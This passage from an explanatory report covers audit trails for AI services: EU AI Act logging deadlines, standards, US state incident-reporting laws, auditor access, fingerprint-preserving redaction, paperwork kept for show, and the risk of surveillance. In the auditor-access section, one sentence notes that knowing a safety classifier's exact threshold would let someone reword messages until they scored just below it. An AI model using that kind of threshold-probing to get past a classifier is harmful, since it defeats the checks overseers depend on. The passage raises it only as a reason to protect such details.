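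These duties under the Act start later than originally planned. An amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, Article 12 applies from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidance that the Commission must publish on monitoring after sale.

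Guidance that still gives August 2026 for high-risk systems is out of date. The first version of Sharif's format has the old date and also states that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognized standards. The adopted text does not require this.

### Standards and American state laws

A standard could fill in the fields that Article 12 omits. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing one on logging by AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which reached the draft-for-comment stage in 2025. A supplier should check its current status before referring to it in a contract. The existing standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI. Naik and colleagues point out that it sets out processes but no method of obtaining technical evidence from a product.

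American state laws on the largest models mostly cover developers' safety plans and incident reports, so they affect logs indirectly. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit. Neither law specifies which fields a request log must contain, but a developer that needs weeks to search its records will struggle to describe an incident within 72 hours.

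California's employment regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for at least four years. A company that uses one AI service for both hiring and customer support would therefore need different retention periods for the two.

### Access for outside auditors

A company that reviews only itself can avoid difficult questions. An outside auditor needs enough access to ask them, but the company also has to protect its customers, its trade secrets and the details of its defences. For example, someone who knew a classifier's exact threshold could reword a message until it scored just below it.

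The supplier can give the auditor access in stages. She first receives totals and the list of policies, then decision records with customers' names replaced by labels. Each customer must have the same label in every record so that she can check that nobody approved their own request. She reads the full text only for the cases in her sample, on the supplier's premises.

The auditor should draw the sample herself from the complete list of requests. If the supplier chose the cases, it could leave out the embarrassing ones, or miss an unfamiliar kind of fault, as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts might have. She should also compare the list with an independent count, such as the mail company's invoice.

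Redacting a name from a record means the record no longer matches its fingerprint. When it writes the record, the supplier can prevent this by computing a fingerprint for each field and then one for the whole list of field fingerprints. To hide Marian Hobbs's name, it gives the auditor that field's fingerprint instead. The auditor can still compute the fingerprint of the whole record and compare it with the copy held outside the company. As with the stored emails, each field's fingerprint needs its own random value.

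Every redaction should carry a reason, such as "customer's name" or "security threshold". If a redaction prevents the auditor from checking a rule, her report should list the rule as undecidable, not passed. Ojewale and colleagues would also log each export of evidence, so the company can later establish who saw which records.

### Accountability, paperwork and surveillance

The argument for audit trails is that companies otherwise lose the facts they need to establish responsibility. Ojewale and colleagues illustrate this with an invented bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The bank must find out which model version answered, what instructions it had, who approved the release and whether anybody had made an emergency change. In many companies, this information is scattered across email and several engineering tools. An audit trail gives the customer and the bank an agreed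 set of facts to use in a dispute. It can also protect staff, who can show which draft they approved if somebody later blames them for another.

Companies may produce records for show. An approver can enter "business need" as the reason for every waiver, which makes the trail useless even if it is complete and protected. *AI Trust OS* describes a public page, intended partly as a sales tool, that summarizes only the checks a company has passed. In the test, only two of the eight connected services passed outright. A customer who saw only those two results would get a false impression, even though the records were accurate.

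Ojewale and colleagues add that audit trails shift the work of accountability from outside watchdogs to the companies themselves, which then control who sees the evidence. This makes outside access essential. The supplier can also record what each review led to. If a year of reviews has uncovered expired waivers and wrongful refusals but led to no policy changes, the reviews are probably a formality.

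The other danger is surveillance. The trail records that Joan Pell took seven minutes over one email and how many drafts she approves in an hour. A manager could use those figures to press her to work faster, and she would then read the drafts less carefully. The trail also records which customers asked for help with their debts, and the supplier's marketing or collections staff might want that information.

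Ojewale and colleagues warn against using the existence of logs to justify watching workers or users, and they want access to be proportionate and auditable. The supplier should therefore tell its staff what the trail records about them, report approval times for the whole team, and open one person's records only for a stated investigation. The database should enforce these limits, since a written policy alone wouldn't stop a collections manager from searching for the word "debt".
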